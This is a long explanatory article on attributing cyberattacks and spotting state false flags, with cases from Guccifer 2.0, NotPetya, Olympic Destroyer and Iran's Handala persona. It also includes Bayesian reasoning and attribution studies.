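The conclusion depends on the prior probability as much as on the evidence. Check Point Research describes an October 2025 attack on Shamir Medical Center in Israel that first appeared to be the work of the Qilin ransomware service, but that Israeli assessments later attributed to Iranian actors. Check Point believes the attack is part of a campaign against Israeli hospitals that began in late 2023. For the next attack on an Israeli hospital, a prior of 3% would therefore be far too low. With a prior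 of 30%, the same absence of encryption and weaker certificate raise the probability to 83%.

The example also leaves out the publication of the stolen data. If stolen data were published half as often in state-run cases as in criminal ones, the 78% would fall to 63%.

### How common is extortion without encryption?

*The State of Ransomware 2025*, a Sophos survey of organisations hit by ransomware, reports that attackers encrypted data in 50% of cases and demanded a ransom without encrypting anything in another 6%. In the rest, defenders stopped the attack before encryption.

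Among organisations that suffered either encryption or extortion, about 11% faced extortion alone, instead of the 40% in the invented example. Using 11% raises the likelihood ratio of absent encryption from 2.25 to 8.4. The chance that a state is behind the attack becomes 93% with the rarer certificate and 57% with the one that criminals can buy. The true share is probably between 11% and 40%, because a survey about ransomware is likely to miss many victims of gangs that only steal data. Even with a ratio of 8.4, absent encryption is weak evidence by itself, because a 3% prior for a state attacker still leaves a 79% chance that the attacker is a criminal.

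### Could criminals buy the same certificate?

Criminals could buy certificates of this kind. In May 2026, Microsoft disrupted a service it calls Fox Tempest, which had charged customers thousands of dollars to sign their malware since at least May 2025 (Microsoft, 2026). Fox Tempest obtained the certificates from Microsoft's signing system, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities. Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours, and Microsoft revoked more than a thousand of them.

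The certificate in the Chaos case also lists Microsoft as its issuer, according to Rapid7's published details, although JUMPSEC says the "Donald Gay" certificates came from SSL.com. No public evidence ties that name to Fox Tempest, whose published certificates are different. Microsoft does list a MuddyWater detection among the malware connected with the service, but this is limited evidence because Microsoft's software has also applied a MuddyWater label to a file that Check Point Research classes as CastleLoader's.

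Check Point Research suggests that the certificate names match because MuddyWater and the criminals may have obtained certificates from the same source. It published this warning in March, two months before Rapid7 described the "Donald Gay" certificate as a shared resource within MuddyWater's toolkit. JUMPSEC disputes Check Point's caution and argues that MuddyWater is a paying customer of the criminal malware service. Its main evidence is a program on the exposed server that installs one of the service's tools. If JUMPSEC is right, the certificate name is less useful for identifying attackers, because closer ties to the criminals mean that MuddyWater shares more of its traces with them.

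The individual certificates are more specific evidence than the names on them. Check Point Research lists three certificates in the name "Donald Gay". Two had signed CastleLoader files, and the third, the one in Rapid7's case, had signed only StageComp. So the intruders used a certificate that, in this list at least, appears only on MuddyWater's malware. A supplier might have issued several certificates in one name and sold them to different customers. If so, the exact certificate should have a likelihood ratio well above 5.

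Some of the evidence on the same list overlaps, however. One of the two StageComp files signed with that certificate is identical to the downloader that Rapid7 found at the victim, so "the downloader is StageComp" and "its certificate has signed StageComp" are largely the same finding. An analyst who counted them separately, with a ratio of 50 for each, would raise the chance that a state was involved from 78% to over 99% without any new evidence. The link between MuddyWater and the domain that the downloader contacted may also depend on this file.

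The link to MuddyWater then depends on whether any other group uses StageComp. JUMPSEC reports that Google, Microsoft and Kaspersky attribute StageComp to MuddyWater, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that Symantec connected it to the certificates in March. If those companies reached their conclusions independently and only MuddyWater uses StageComp, the link is strong whoever sold the certificate. If they relied on one another's labels, the link is weaker than the number of companies suggests.

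### What "moderate confidence" means

US intelligence agencies, whose terms many companies borrow, use "moderate confidence" to mean that information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Confidence is different from probability, so an analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. In the invented example, the analyst might say that a state is probably responsible, at 78%, but with only low or moderate confidence, because learning who could buy the certificate might lower the probability to 26%.

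Rapid7 has moderate confidence in the link with MuddyWater. It gives no separate confidence level for the motive, writing only that money was "unlikely to be the primary objective". It infers this partly from the absence of encryption and partly from what MuddyWater usually does. If MuddyWater was responsible, the inference about motive is reasonable, but the operator may also have hoped to be paid.

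JUMPSEC handles this better by rating each claim in its report separately, so readers can reject one without discarding the rest. It has high confidence that the exposed server belonged to MuddyWater and medium-high confidence that the group controlled a second server. It has low confidence that a third server was MuddyWater's alone, since LeakNet uses the same platform.

The labels also tend to disappear when others repeat a finding. Palmer (2026), in *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Poses as Ransomware Gang to Mask Espionage*, reports an account of the Chaos case by another security company, NCC Group. The account offers no new technical evidence, but the article states as fact that MuddyWater posed as Chaos. A reader who treated this as a second confirmation would count Rapid7's finding twice and miss that Rapid7 had only moderate confidence in it.

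Investigators have a harder time reaching a confident attribution when attackers try to prevent it. For comparison, Group-IB has attributed a different campaign to MuddyWater with high confidence, citing the group's tools and methods. In that campaign, the attackers e-mailed malicious Word documents that installed a backdoor called Phoenix, and they did not pose as criminals.

### Testing the methods

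Researchers can rarely check an attribution method because they seldom know who carried out an attack. In *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises*, Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by using data from a hacking contest at the 2013 DEF CON security conference, where twenty teams attacked one another's computers while defending their own. The organisers recorded all the traffic, which contains around 10 million attacks, each with a known culprit.

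The researchers trained several machine-learning programs on the first 90% of the attacks against each team, then tested how often they identified the attacker in the remaining 10%. The best program was right 37% of the time, compared with about 5% for random guessing among the 19 possible culprits.

Most of its errors involved what Nunes and colleagues call deception, which they define as several teams using the same attack code against the same target. This definition is loose, because teams could see the code that others used against them and reuse it within minutes, and they may have copied it because it worked rather than to frame anyone. Copies also made up almost 90% of all attacks, so they would have caused most of the errors even if they had been no harder to attribute than the originals. The study shows that shared code makes attribution harder, but it does not measure how well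 anyone can detect a deliberate disguise.

The researchers tried to reduce the confusion by removing some copies from the training data. Accuracy rose to 42% when they kept only the copies from the three teams that used each piece of code most often, but fell to 34% when they kept only those from the team that used it first. The copies therefore held useful information about who tended to copy what.

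*Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up on the same contest, first narrowed the list of suspects with logical rules. Some rules always hold, while others hold only until contrary evidence defeats them. For example, a team that reused another's code might be the culprit unless the timing made that unlikely. With the shorter list, accuracy rose from 37% to 62%. The analyst can also see which arguments survived and why, which is harder with an ordinary machine-learning program.

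Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, and neither tested inferences about motive. The programs chose from a closed list of teams, and every team's motive was to win.

Rani and colleagues expect automated attribution to be faster than human analysts and less prone to error and bias. In tests on real attacks, however, the answers counted as correct usually come from security companies' published attributions. A program that scores well may only have learned to reproduce those attributions, including their mistakes.

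Large language models can read threat reports directly, but they have the same problem, and they may also be remembering a published answer they saw during training. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 threat reports and found that they gave inconsistent answers and were overconfident. Extra training on examples only partly helped. Today's models are much more capable, so the accuracy figures are out of date. Overconfidence still deserves testing, because a wrong attribution does more harm when it is labeled high confidence.

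A fair test of how well people or machines infer motive would need cases in which the truth came out later through a confession, a trial or seized records. The test-takers would see only the evidence investigators had in the first weeks, and the cases would have to be obscure or recent enough that no test-taker already knew the outcome.

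## How were known false flags exposed?

A few cases come close to meeting that standard, because prosecutors later published evidence that outsiders lacked in the first weeks. The three best documented are the persona Guccifer 2.0 (2016) and two pieces of malware, NotPetya (2017) and Olympic Destroyer (2018). US prosecutors have charged GRU officers over all three. Russia denies involvement, and none of the officers has stood trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020) notes that the charges are only accusations.

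### Guccifer 2.0

On 14 June 2016 the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, announced that Russian government hackers had broken into its network. CrowdStrike, the security company it had hired, blamed two Russian intelligence services. The next day somebody using the name Guccifer 2.0 started a blog, mocked CrowdStrike, and posted stolen documents to support the claim that a "lone hacker" had done it.

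A week later Guccifer 2.0 gave an interview to Motherboard, a technology news site. He claimed to be Romanian, like Guccifer, the jailed hacker whose name he had borrowed. He said he disliked Russians, did not care about Donald Trump and was a "freedom fighter". Anyone who believed him would see the theft as the work of a show-off, unconnected to a foreign government's wishes for the coming election.

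Some people believed Guccifer 2.0, and others were unsure. Six weeks after the first post, the New York Times article *Is D.N.C. Email Hacker a Person or a Russian Front?* (2016) reported that experts could not agree. In August, Roger Stone, a longtime associate of Trump, argued in an article that Guccifer 2.0 really was the hacker and that the Democrats were blaming Russia to hide their embarrassment.

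Motherboard's *‘Guccifer 2.0’ Is Likely a Russian Government Attempt to Cover Up* made the case against Guccifer 2.0 the day after his first post. Nobody in the security world had heard of him before the DNC accused Russia, and he ended a sentence with ")))", which Russians often type in place of a smiley. Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, found the operation "too smooth for one hacker" because it had leaked files and handled several media outlets within a day.

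The documents held further clues in their metadata, the information a program stores about a file's history. Dark Reading's *Lone Hacker Taking Credit For DNC Breach Is Likely Russian, Says Researcher* reports that the username on one was Феликс Эдмундович, the first name and patronymic of Felix Dzerzhinsky, who founded the Soviet secret police. The computer that processed a document for the news site Gawker had Russian language settings, but the copy on the blog showed no sign of them.

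Observers disagreed about what the Cyrillic traces meant. emptywheel's *The Two Intelligence Agency Theory of Handing Trump the Election* (2016), a post on a national security blog, quotes an account that treated them as a mistake the intruders corrected once it became public. Guccifer 2.0 called them his personal "watermark". The blog's later post *On the New (and Not-So New) Claims about Guccifer 2.0* argued that somebody had set the metadata to Cyrillic on purpose. Even that would not rule out Russia, because a Russian officer could have typed the name as a joke. The researcher known as Pwn All The Things judged that the documents alone linked the operation only weakly to Russia, but that the link was strong when combined with the other evidence.

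Motherboard's reporter also used Google Translate to switch the interview to Romanian, which was harder for Guccifer 2.0 to prepare for. According to Motherboard's *Why Does DNC Hacker Guccifer 2.0 Talk Like This*, Romanian speakers who read the transcript noticed badly built sentences, an odd word for "watermark", and accented letters, which native speakers seldom bother with in a chat. When asked to explain the hack in Romanian, Guccifer 2.0 refused to "waste" his time.

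This was good evidence that he was not Romanian, but much weaker evidence that he was Russian. He sometimes dropped "a" and "the" in English, but speakers of many Slavic languages do that. M.J. Connolly, a linguist at Boston College, saw "no smoking gun" and thought the writer might be Moldovan. Testing someone's Romanian would catch fewer impostors today, because a language model can supply fluent Romanian in seconds.

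In July 2018 US prosecutors charged twelve GRU officers over the theft and the leaks. They allege that between 4:19 and 4:56 pm Moscow time on 15 June 2016, officers logged in to a server run by GRU Unit 74455 and searched for phrases including "some hundred sheets", "think twice about" and "company's competence" in English, and "widely known translation" in Russian. The first Guccifer 2.0 post appeared at 7:02 that evening and contained all three English phrases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers*, the persona was meant to undermine the allegations against Russia.

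The search records, if genuine, settle what the public clues could not. One odd phrase might match by chance, but someone unconnected to the post is very unlikely to have searched for several of them in the three hours before they appeared together in it. Prosecutors also traced payments. They allege that the officers used one pool of bitcoin both to buy the private network account from which they ran Guccifer 2.0's Twitter profile and to rent the server for DCLeaks, another leak site, supposedly founded by "American hacktivists".

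The persona remained useful to its operators after experts had recognized it as fake. Prosecutors allege that it gave stolen files to a congressional candidate who had asked for them, and sent 2.5 gigabytes of data to a lobbyist who also ran a political news site. A reporter who received some documents offered to write about them.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, malware disabled computers at Ukrainian banks, newspapers and electricity companies, then spread through connected networks to other countries. Infected screens showed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. The program closely resembled Petya, genuine ransomware from 2016. That day, *Schroedinger’s Pet(ya)* (2017), from the security company Kaspersky, reported a new wave of ransomware. Kaspersky added a correction within a day, after its analysts had studied how the malware locked the disk.

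To restore victims' data after payment, ransomware attackers must be able to send each victim the right key. Typically, the malware creates a key on the victim's computer, locks the data with it, and then encrypts the key so that only the attackers can read it. It shows the encrypted key to the victim as an "installation ID". The victim sends this ID with the payment, and the attackers recover the key from it.

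NotPetya also displayed an installation ID. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* showed that this ID was random data unrelated to the decryption key, so the attackers could not have unlocked a victim's disk even if the victim had paid and sent the ID.

A reader objected in the comments that the attackers might keep a table matching each ID to its key. That would work only if every infected computer reported its key to them, and malware that spreads between machines inside a company cannot rely on an outside connection. Still, the objection shows that a random ID is weaker proof of a wiper than it first seems.

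Matt Suiche (2017), in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*, found separate evidence by comparing the new code with the original. The 2016 program saved a recoverable copy of each disk section before changing it. The 2017 version overwrote 18 sections without saving them. Suiche conceded that these sections are empty on most machines, which is why he called the damage sloppy.

He also noticed that a text file left on the computer held a second key, which was in a different format and seemed to be real. Some individual files might therefore have been recoverable in principle, even though the disk as a whole was not.

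Incompetent criminals could have produced much of this. At a webinar that week, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of Kaspersky called the attack a wiper but, as Threatpost reported, left others to judge whether that was intentional. Suiche thought it was, because someone had altered working ransomware so that it no longer worked, partly by editing the finished program directly. He suggested the ransom note was a lure for the media, meant to make people suspect mysterious criminals rather than a state. The attack was also a poor way to make money, as the widespread WannaCry ransomware had shown a few weeks earlier.

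The method of delivery supports Suiche's view. The attackers hid NotPetya in updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses use to file taxes. Virus Bulletin's *48 hours after initial reports, many mysteries remain around the latest ransomware/wiper* (2017) lists this among the facts researchers had established within two days. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020) alleges that the intruders planted their first malicious update in April and used it to collect the official registration numbers of the companies that installed it. This gave them more than two months of quiet access to Ukrainian companies, which a thief could have sold or used for fraud, but they used it to deliver a $300 ransom demand.

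The same indictment, from October 2020, calls the ransom demand "a ruse". It charges six officers of Unit 74455, some of whom allegedly celebrated after the attack. The charges came 40 months after the attack, which most of the world had taken for ransomware for about a day. Three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion, and insurers and their customers went to court over whether such losses resulted from an act of war.

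### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, an attack shut down display screens, Wi-Fi and the Games' website. Visitors could not print their tickets. At one ski resort the malware stopped the gates and lifts. It spread by stealing passwords, then wiped files and left computers unable to start.

No one claimed the attack, and the false clues were all in the code. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* recounts how researchers soon found resemblances to several countries' hackers. The security company Intezer announced links to Chinese groups, while Cisco's security research team, Talos, pointed out similarities to NotPetya. Microsoft reported that the malware used a particular leaked exploit, then withdrew the claim. Other code resembled the work of Lazarus, a group widely believed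 to work for North Korea, which had an obvious motive to disrupt South Korea's Olympics.

The strongest clue pointing to Lazarus was a Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools place near the start of most Windows programs. It lists the tools and versions used to build the program and how many components each tool contributed. Programmers rarely look at it, so analysts can use it as a kind of fingerprint. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper was identical to one in an older Lazarus wiper, and Kaspersky found no other file, clean or malicious, with the same header.

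Some of Kaspersky's researchers were still suspicious, partly because North Korea was using the Games to improve relations and its leader's sister attended the opening ceremony. The attackers had also copied Lazarus's technique of protecting parts of its malware with passwords, but in a way that defeated its purpose. Lazarus used passwords of 30 or more characters and kept them out of the program. Olympic Destroyer used "123" and stored it in its own code.

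Igor Soumenkov, whom Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* credits with the discovery, found that the header didn't match the wiper it was supposed to describe. The header listed the components of a program made with Visual Studio 6, which Microsoft released in 1998. But the wiper referred to a Windows file that did not yet exist then, and it began with start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.

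Kaspersky then rebuilt nearly the same program with the 2010 tools, to see what an honest header would look like.

| Component | Header found in the wiper | Header after rebuilding the code |
|---|---|---|
| C files | 11, made with the 1998 tools | 58, made with the 2010 tools |
| C++ files | 3, made with the 1998 tools | 14, made with the 2010 tools |
| Functions imported from Windows | 77 | 99 |

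The attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus file into their own. An exact match should perhaps have raised suspicion anyway, because the header counts a program's components. Two different programs by the same developers would probably share tools but seldom have exactly the same number of components.

Another copy of the wiper, uploaded from France to a malware-scanning website on the day of the attack, helped confirm the forgery. It had a genuine header, and it shut computers down at once instead of waiting an hour. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had made a new version in a hurry and forgotten to paste in the false header. The copy's internal timestamp reads 10:42 GMT. Prosecutors later said the attackers released the wiper at the Games' technology contractor at about 7:42 p.m. Korean time, which is 10:42 GMT. An attacker can fake a timestamp too, but the match supports Kaspersky's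 account.

Exposing the forgery in Olympic Destroyer did not reveal who had made it. Kaspersky, which is based in Moscow, noted that the attackers shared some habits with a Russian-speaking group but named no culprit. It also considered whether Lazarus had forged its own fingerprint badly in order to look framed, but found this unlikely because Lazarus could not have relied on anyone being skilled enough to notice. Cisco Talos concluded in *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* that the software alone was not enough to determine who was responsible.

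US intelligence officials, who had other kinds of evidence, were already more certain. About two weeks after the attack, The Washington Post reported that they blamed the GRU and believed it had tried to frame North Korea, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. Kaspersky dismissed articles based on anonymous officials as rumour. In October 2020, prosecutors gave the same account in the indictment that also covers NotPetya. They allege that in the months before the attack, GRU officers studied samples of Lazarus malware to imitate them. Announcing the charges, Demers called this the group's second failed false flag, after NotPetya (*Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*).

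Prosecutors describe the attack as revenge for the International Olympic Committee's decision of 5 December 2017 to bar Russian athletes from competing under their flag, after investigators had uncovered state-sponsored doping. But according to the prosecutors' own timeline, the officers were preparing phishing e-mails about the Games from early November, a month before the ban, so the ban cannot have started the operation. Resentment remains a plausible motive, because many Russian athletes had already missed the 2016 Summer Olympics over the same scandal.

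One of the six officers, Anatoliy Kovalev, allegedly also sent phishing e-mails to Russian property companies and car dealers, apparently for personal profit. If so, an investigator who saw only those e-mails would have been right to infer an ordinary criminal motive.

### Four more cases

In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French network TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. Their claimed identity was believable because jihadist gunmen had attacked Paris three months earlier. By June, French investigators suspected the Russian group known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, and the security company FireEye had found that the CyberCaliphate's website shared infrastructure with that group. Britain publicly blamed the GRU in 2018.

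In the Sony Pictures case of 2014, the attackers' demands kept changing. An e-mail to executives three days before the attack asked for money. Once the attackers had disabled the company's computers, people speaking for them complained about Sony's treatment of its staff and called for equality. Their messages did not concentrate on the film *The Interview* until December. It is hard to see why a gang after money would stop asking for it, or why an angry employee would care about the film. The evidence that pointed to the culprit, however, was reused material. Adamov and Carlsson note that analysts matched the malware, domain names and internet addresses to earlier North Korean campaigns. The FBI blamed North Korea within a month, and US prosecutors announced charges against a North Korean programmer in 2018.

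The attackers behind WhisperGate disguised the January 2022 attack in two ways. Messages on defaced Ukrainian government websites, written in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish, made the attackers look like Polish nationalists, and the wiper displayed a ransom note. Polish officials soon pointed out that the Polish was not written by a native speaker, and Microsoft reported within days that the malware had no way to recover data. The dispute over which GRU unit was responsible lasted much longer. Adamov and Carlsson later gave the attack's technical traces to eight machine-learning programs, and five classified the attack as the work of Sandworm, the name researchers use for Unit 74455, instead of Unit 29155.

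British and American agencies announced in October 2019 that Turla, a Russian espionage group, had broken into the systems of an Iranian hacking group, taken its tools and used its access to reach victims in the Middle East. Those victims would have found genuine Iranian malware, and the Iranians had in fact hacked some of them first. Turla may have wanted the access more than the disguise. The agencies could tell the groups apart because they watched both groups' infrastructure and saw the same malware receive commands from Iranian servers and later from Turla's.

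Brian Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, both then at Kaspersky, had described many of these tricks in a 2016 conference paper, *Wave Your False Flags!*, more than a year before somebody pasted a North Korean header into Olympic Destroyer. They showed how attackers could manipulate each of the clues that analysts rely on, such as timestamps, language traces, servers, shared code and choice of victims. In one case, a victim noticed Turla, which then installed a rare Chinese program to mislead the investigators.

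### What gave the disguises away

Researchers usually began to doubt a disguise long before anyone could prove who was behind it.

| Operation | Disguise | What gave it away | First public doubts | First announced US charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Extortionists or activists | Reused malware and servers | Days | 45 months |
| TV5Monde, 2015 | Islamic State hackers | Servers shared with a known group | 2 months | None |
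| Guccifer 2.0, 2016 | Lone Romanian | Timing, metadata, poor Romanian | 1 day | 25 months |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Ransomware gang | No way to recover the disk | 1 day | 40 months |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea | Header that did not fit the code | Days | 32 months |
| WhisperGate, 2022 | Polish nationalists, ransomware gang | No way to recover data, poor Polish | Days | 29 months |

Most of the disguises failed because the attackers faked one thing and neglected another that should have agreed with it. Some copied a ransom note but provided no way to restore files after payment. Others copied the record of how another program was built but built their own differently. Faking everything consistently takes far more work. To make the forged header in Olympic Destroyer match the program, the attackers would have had to rebuild their wiper with twenty-year-old tools, and perhaps give it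 the same number of parts as the Lazarus program.

Time pressure made the deception harder to maintain. Guccifer 2.0's operators had one day after CrowdStrike's accusation to invent him, which was too little time to learn the Romanian he claimed to speak. The Olympic attackers apparently forgot about their own forgery during the attack.

Some operators gave themselves away by reusing infrastructure, rather than through flaws in their disguises. Investigators used such overlaps to link the CyberCaliphate to known Russian servers and Guccifer 2.0 to DCLeaks. These links are not conclusive, since a skilled attacker could use another group's servers, as Turla did.

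Motive also played a part in exposing Olympic Destroyer. Kaspersky's analysts thought North Korea had little reason to attack, so they rechecked a fingerprint that seemed to link it conclusively to the malware. They then based their conclusion on the code alone. If they had rejected the fingerprint because the motive seemed wrong, they would have been right only by luck. The same reasoning would have failed if North Korea had been friendly in public and hostile in private.

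### The disguises that nobody noticed

All of this evidence comes from false flags that failed. A successful one is recorded as someone else's attack. Ten known cases could come from twelve attempts or from a thousand, so we can't infer from them how often false flags succeed.

The missing cases also distort what researchers learn from the exposed ones. Suppose a spy service runs 100 false flags, 20 of them careless and 80 careful, and investigators expose 15 of the careless ones and 4 of the careful ones. Of the 19 exposed cases, 79% are careless. A researcher who studied only those cases would conclude that attackers who fake evidence are usually careless, even though most of the operations were careful and 76 of those 80 went unexposed.

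The known cases are unrepresentative in other ways. Prosecutors attribute all three of the main ones to Unit 74455, at least in part, and charged Kovalev in both indictments, so apparent patterns in false flags may partly reflect one unit's habits. These operations were also famous. Dozens of companies examined Olympic Destroyer, and a hotel gave Kaspersky administrator access to one of its servers. When a small firm receives a ransom note, one technician may spend a week on the case, with no reason to doubt the note and a strong incentive to get the computers running again.

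Attackers can also learn from exposure. Kaspersky suggested that Olympic Destroyer might have been an experiment to see how researchers reacted to planted clues, so that the attackers could build a better false flag next time. No direct evidence supports this, but any attacker could read Kaspersky's explanation of the mismatched header and avoid repeating the mistake.

Investigators can sometimes estimate how many false flags they have missed if they obtain a second, independent list, using the same method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose companies have exposed 12 false flags by one service, and a leak of its internal files then reveals 10, of which 4 were already known. If the leak is a fair sample, companies had caught about 40%, and the true total is about 30 (12 divided by 0.4).

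A leak that could be used to estimate the share of false flags that go undetected may already exist. Adamov and Carlsson report that in 2025 The Insider obtained logs from an unprotected server belonging to Unit 29155, and learned that the unit's hackers had regularly used false flags in disinformation campaigns. But a unit that leaves its server unprotected has probably been careless elsewhere too. Outsiders would then have caught a larger share of its false flags than of other units', so an estimate based on its files would be too low.

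## How can a genuine hacktivist group be told from a government front?

Investigators can miss a false flag, but they can also mistake real people for a spy service's invention. Handala and Anonymous Sudan, two self-described activist groups, both looked suspicious because they appeared suddenly, claimed to be avenging wrongs against Palestinians or Muslims, and hurt targets that volunteers rarely manage to hurt. Security companies called both groups government fronts. US authorities have since tied Handala to Iran's intelligence ministry, but they charged two Sudanese brothers with running Anonymous Sudan.

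### Signs of a cover

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who had co-written the 2016 paper on false flags while at Kaspersky, later proposed nine "soft indicators" for judging a hacktivist group when no technical evidence links it to a state. SentinelOne's *Hacktivism and State-Sponsored Knock-Offs* sets them out as questions:

- **Pedigree:** where did the group come from, and what has it done before?
- **Continuity:** what does it do after its first attack?
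- **Sourcing:** how did it get the material it leaks?
- **Release:** how does it publish and promote that material?
- **Benefit:** who gains, who loses, and who ought to lose but doesn't?
- **Objectives:** does it keep working towards its stated cause?
- **Secondary effects:** does it seem to want press coverage, a government response or regional tension?
- **Targeting:** what would it have to know to choose and reach these victims?
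- **Identity:** what ties one claim to the next, and could somebody else take over the name?

Guerrero-Saade's example of a probably genuine group is the Belarusian Cyber Partisans, who oppose President Lukashenko. They first leaked government files, then locked the state railway's computers in the hope of slowing Russian troop movements. They grew bolder over time without a sudden jump in skill, and they mostly used free services and common tools. They said they worked with a union of current and former Belarusian security officers, which would explain how they chose their targets. By contrast, it was unclear how Indra, a group with no known past, knew exactly which companies in Syria were allegedly helping Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

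The indicators are not weighted, and they can suggest that a group is a front without identifying its sponsor. Guerrero-Saade suspected that the Yemen Cyber Army was a Russian front. The researcher Simin Kargar later considered whether Iran was behind it, and the FBI then connected the group's 2018 activity to an Iranian company. It is still unclear who was responsible for the group's 2015 activity, because somebody may have taken over the name in between.

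Guerrero-Saade admits to "a tendency towards default skepticism", and SentinelOne's Walter concludes in *Hacktivism and War* that most high-impact hacktivism reported today is "fictivism", run by states. An analyst who starts with that belief needs little further evidence to call a new group a front.

### Handala

Handala opened a Telegram channel on 18 December 2023, during the war in Gaza. It took its name and logo from a character the Palestinian cartoonist Naji al-Ali created in 1969. It published files stolen from Israeli officials and companies and presented itself as an independent group responding to Israel's actions in Gaza. Recorded Future's *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026) treats this persona as a cover that gave Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS) deniability.

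On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Handala claimed responsibility for a cyberattack on Stryker, an American maker of hospital equipment. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* reports that the attackers wiped more than 200,000 devices by misusing the remote-wipe feature of Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage staff computers and phones. SecurityWeek puts the number in the thousands. Prosecutors say the attack interfered with emergency care in Maryland, where some clinicians had to describe patients' conditions by radio.

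The scale of the damage is weaker evidence of state involvement than it seems, because anyone who gains control of the right administrator account can use the same feature. Handala's stated motive is more informative. The group called the attack retaliation for "ongoing cyber assaults against the infrastructure of the Axis of Resistance", meaning Iran and the armed groups allied with it. Iran's government had the same grievance, so if the ministry ordered the attack, the stated motive was close to the truth even though Handala hid who was responsible.

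On 19 March the Justice Department announced that it had seized four of the operation's internet domains. Two carried the Handala name. The others belonged to Homeland Justice, a persona that had claimed thefts from Albania's government in 2022, and to Karma, which had attacked Israel. The FBI linked all four through shared leak sites, Iranian internet addresses and common methods. Investigators also found that Handala's e-mail account had sent death threats to two critics of the Iranian government. The sender professed loyalty to Iran's supreme leader and offered $250,000 for the victims' murder.

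An Iranian address shows where someone connected from, but not who employed them. The link to the older personas is stronger evidence, since the Albanian attacks had a motive that Palestinian activists are unlikely to share. Albania shelters the Mujahedeen-e-Khalq, an exiled group that has called for the overthrow of Iran's government. The Record reports that the hackers had been inside Albania's networks for over a year, which takes far more patience than most activists need. DomainTools' *MOIS Linked MOIST GRASSHOPPER / Homeland Justice / KarmaBelow80 / Handala Hackers* traces a continuous line from Homeland Justice in 2022 to Karma in late 2023 and Handala from 2024. DomainTools' *Handala* (2026) calls the three "interchangeable operational veneers" over one capability.

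These are still allegations. A court authorised the seizure, but the government had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires, and its announcement named no defendants. The announcement also gave more evidence that the sites were connected to each other and to Iran than that they were connected to the ministry. Several security companies had reached the same conclusion about the ministry, which makes that link more credible.

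Handala restored its website within a day of the U.S. seizing its domains (Vicens, *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains*). It also carried on after airstrikes that, according to Israeli officials, killed several of the people behind it. In October 2026, *Iran-linked Handala hacking group sends bouquets and letters to Israel polling sites* (Combs, 2026) described the group's Telegram posts showing flowers and letters outside voting centres. Continuity, one of Guerrero-Saade's nine indicators, would by now count in the group's favour.

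Iran now cares less about hiding its link to Handala. Recorded Future judges that Iran's intelligence ministry now uses the name openly because it frightens people. Iranian media call the group a "strategic front" in the war. In April 2026 a new persona, the Handala Popular Resistance Front, claimed to have set fire to an Israeli security officer's car. Recorded Future thinks the ministry let it use the Handala name to attract recruits for physical attacks.

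In August 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned several Iranian hackers who allegedly worked for the same ministry. *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’* (Starks, 2026) links them to the Mabna Institute in Tehran. They belonged to a different team, so the sanctions do not strengthen the case against Handala, but the allegations illustrate how state hackers can also have personal motives. The Treasury alleged that some members put their own profits ahead of the ministry's operations. According to *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* (Greig, 2026), several allegedly attacked Iranian companies or stole cryptocurrency from people in Iran.

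### Volunteers with a state behind them

The pro-Russian groups Cyber Army of Russia Reborn and NoName057(16) do not fit well as either genuine hacktivists or government fronts. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced two indictments against Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian woman accused of working for both groups. She pleaded not guilty.

Prosecutors allege that the GRU founded, funded and directed Cyber Army of Russia Reborn. Someone using a nickname associated with at least one GRU officer told its leaders what kinds of victims to attack, and his organisation paid for subscriptions to denial-of-service-for-hire services. Yet at times the group had more than a hundred members, some of them minors. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners reported that the group's administrators grew unhappy with the GRU's support, including its funding, in 2024 and helped set up a new group, Z-Pentest.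 This dispute is evidence that the group was more than a persona invented by the GRU.

Evidence of the GRU connection predates the charges. According to *A bear in wolf's clothing*, a 2023 report by the Australian security company CyberCX, researchers in 2022 saw Cyber Army of Russia Reborn and two similar groups publish files stolen in GRU wiper attacks within 24 hours of the break-ins. It adds that Ukraine's computer emergency team found in 2023 that somebody had posted the plan for a GRU attack, including the destructive script and the target's address, in Cyber Army of Russia Reborn's Telegram channel before the attack.

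NoName057(16) attacks government websites, banks and railways in countries that support Ukraine. Prosecutors describe it as a covert project and say some of its members worked for a technology organisation created in 2018 by order of Russia's president. That organisation allegedly helped write DDoSia, a program that volunteers around the world install so that their computers join the attacks. The group posts a daily ranking of volunteers and pays those at the top in cryptocurrency.

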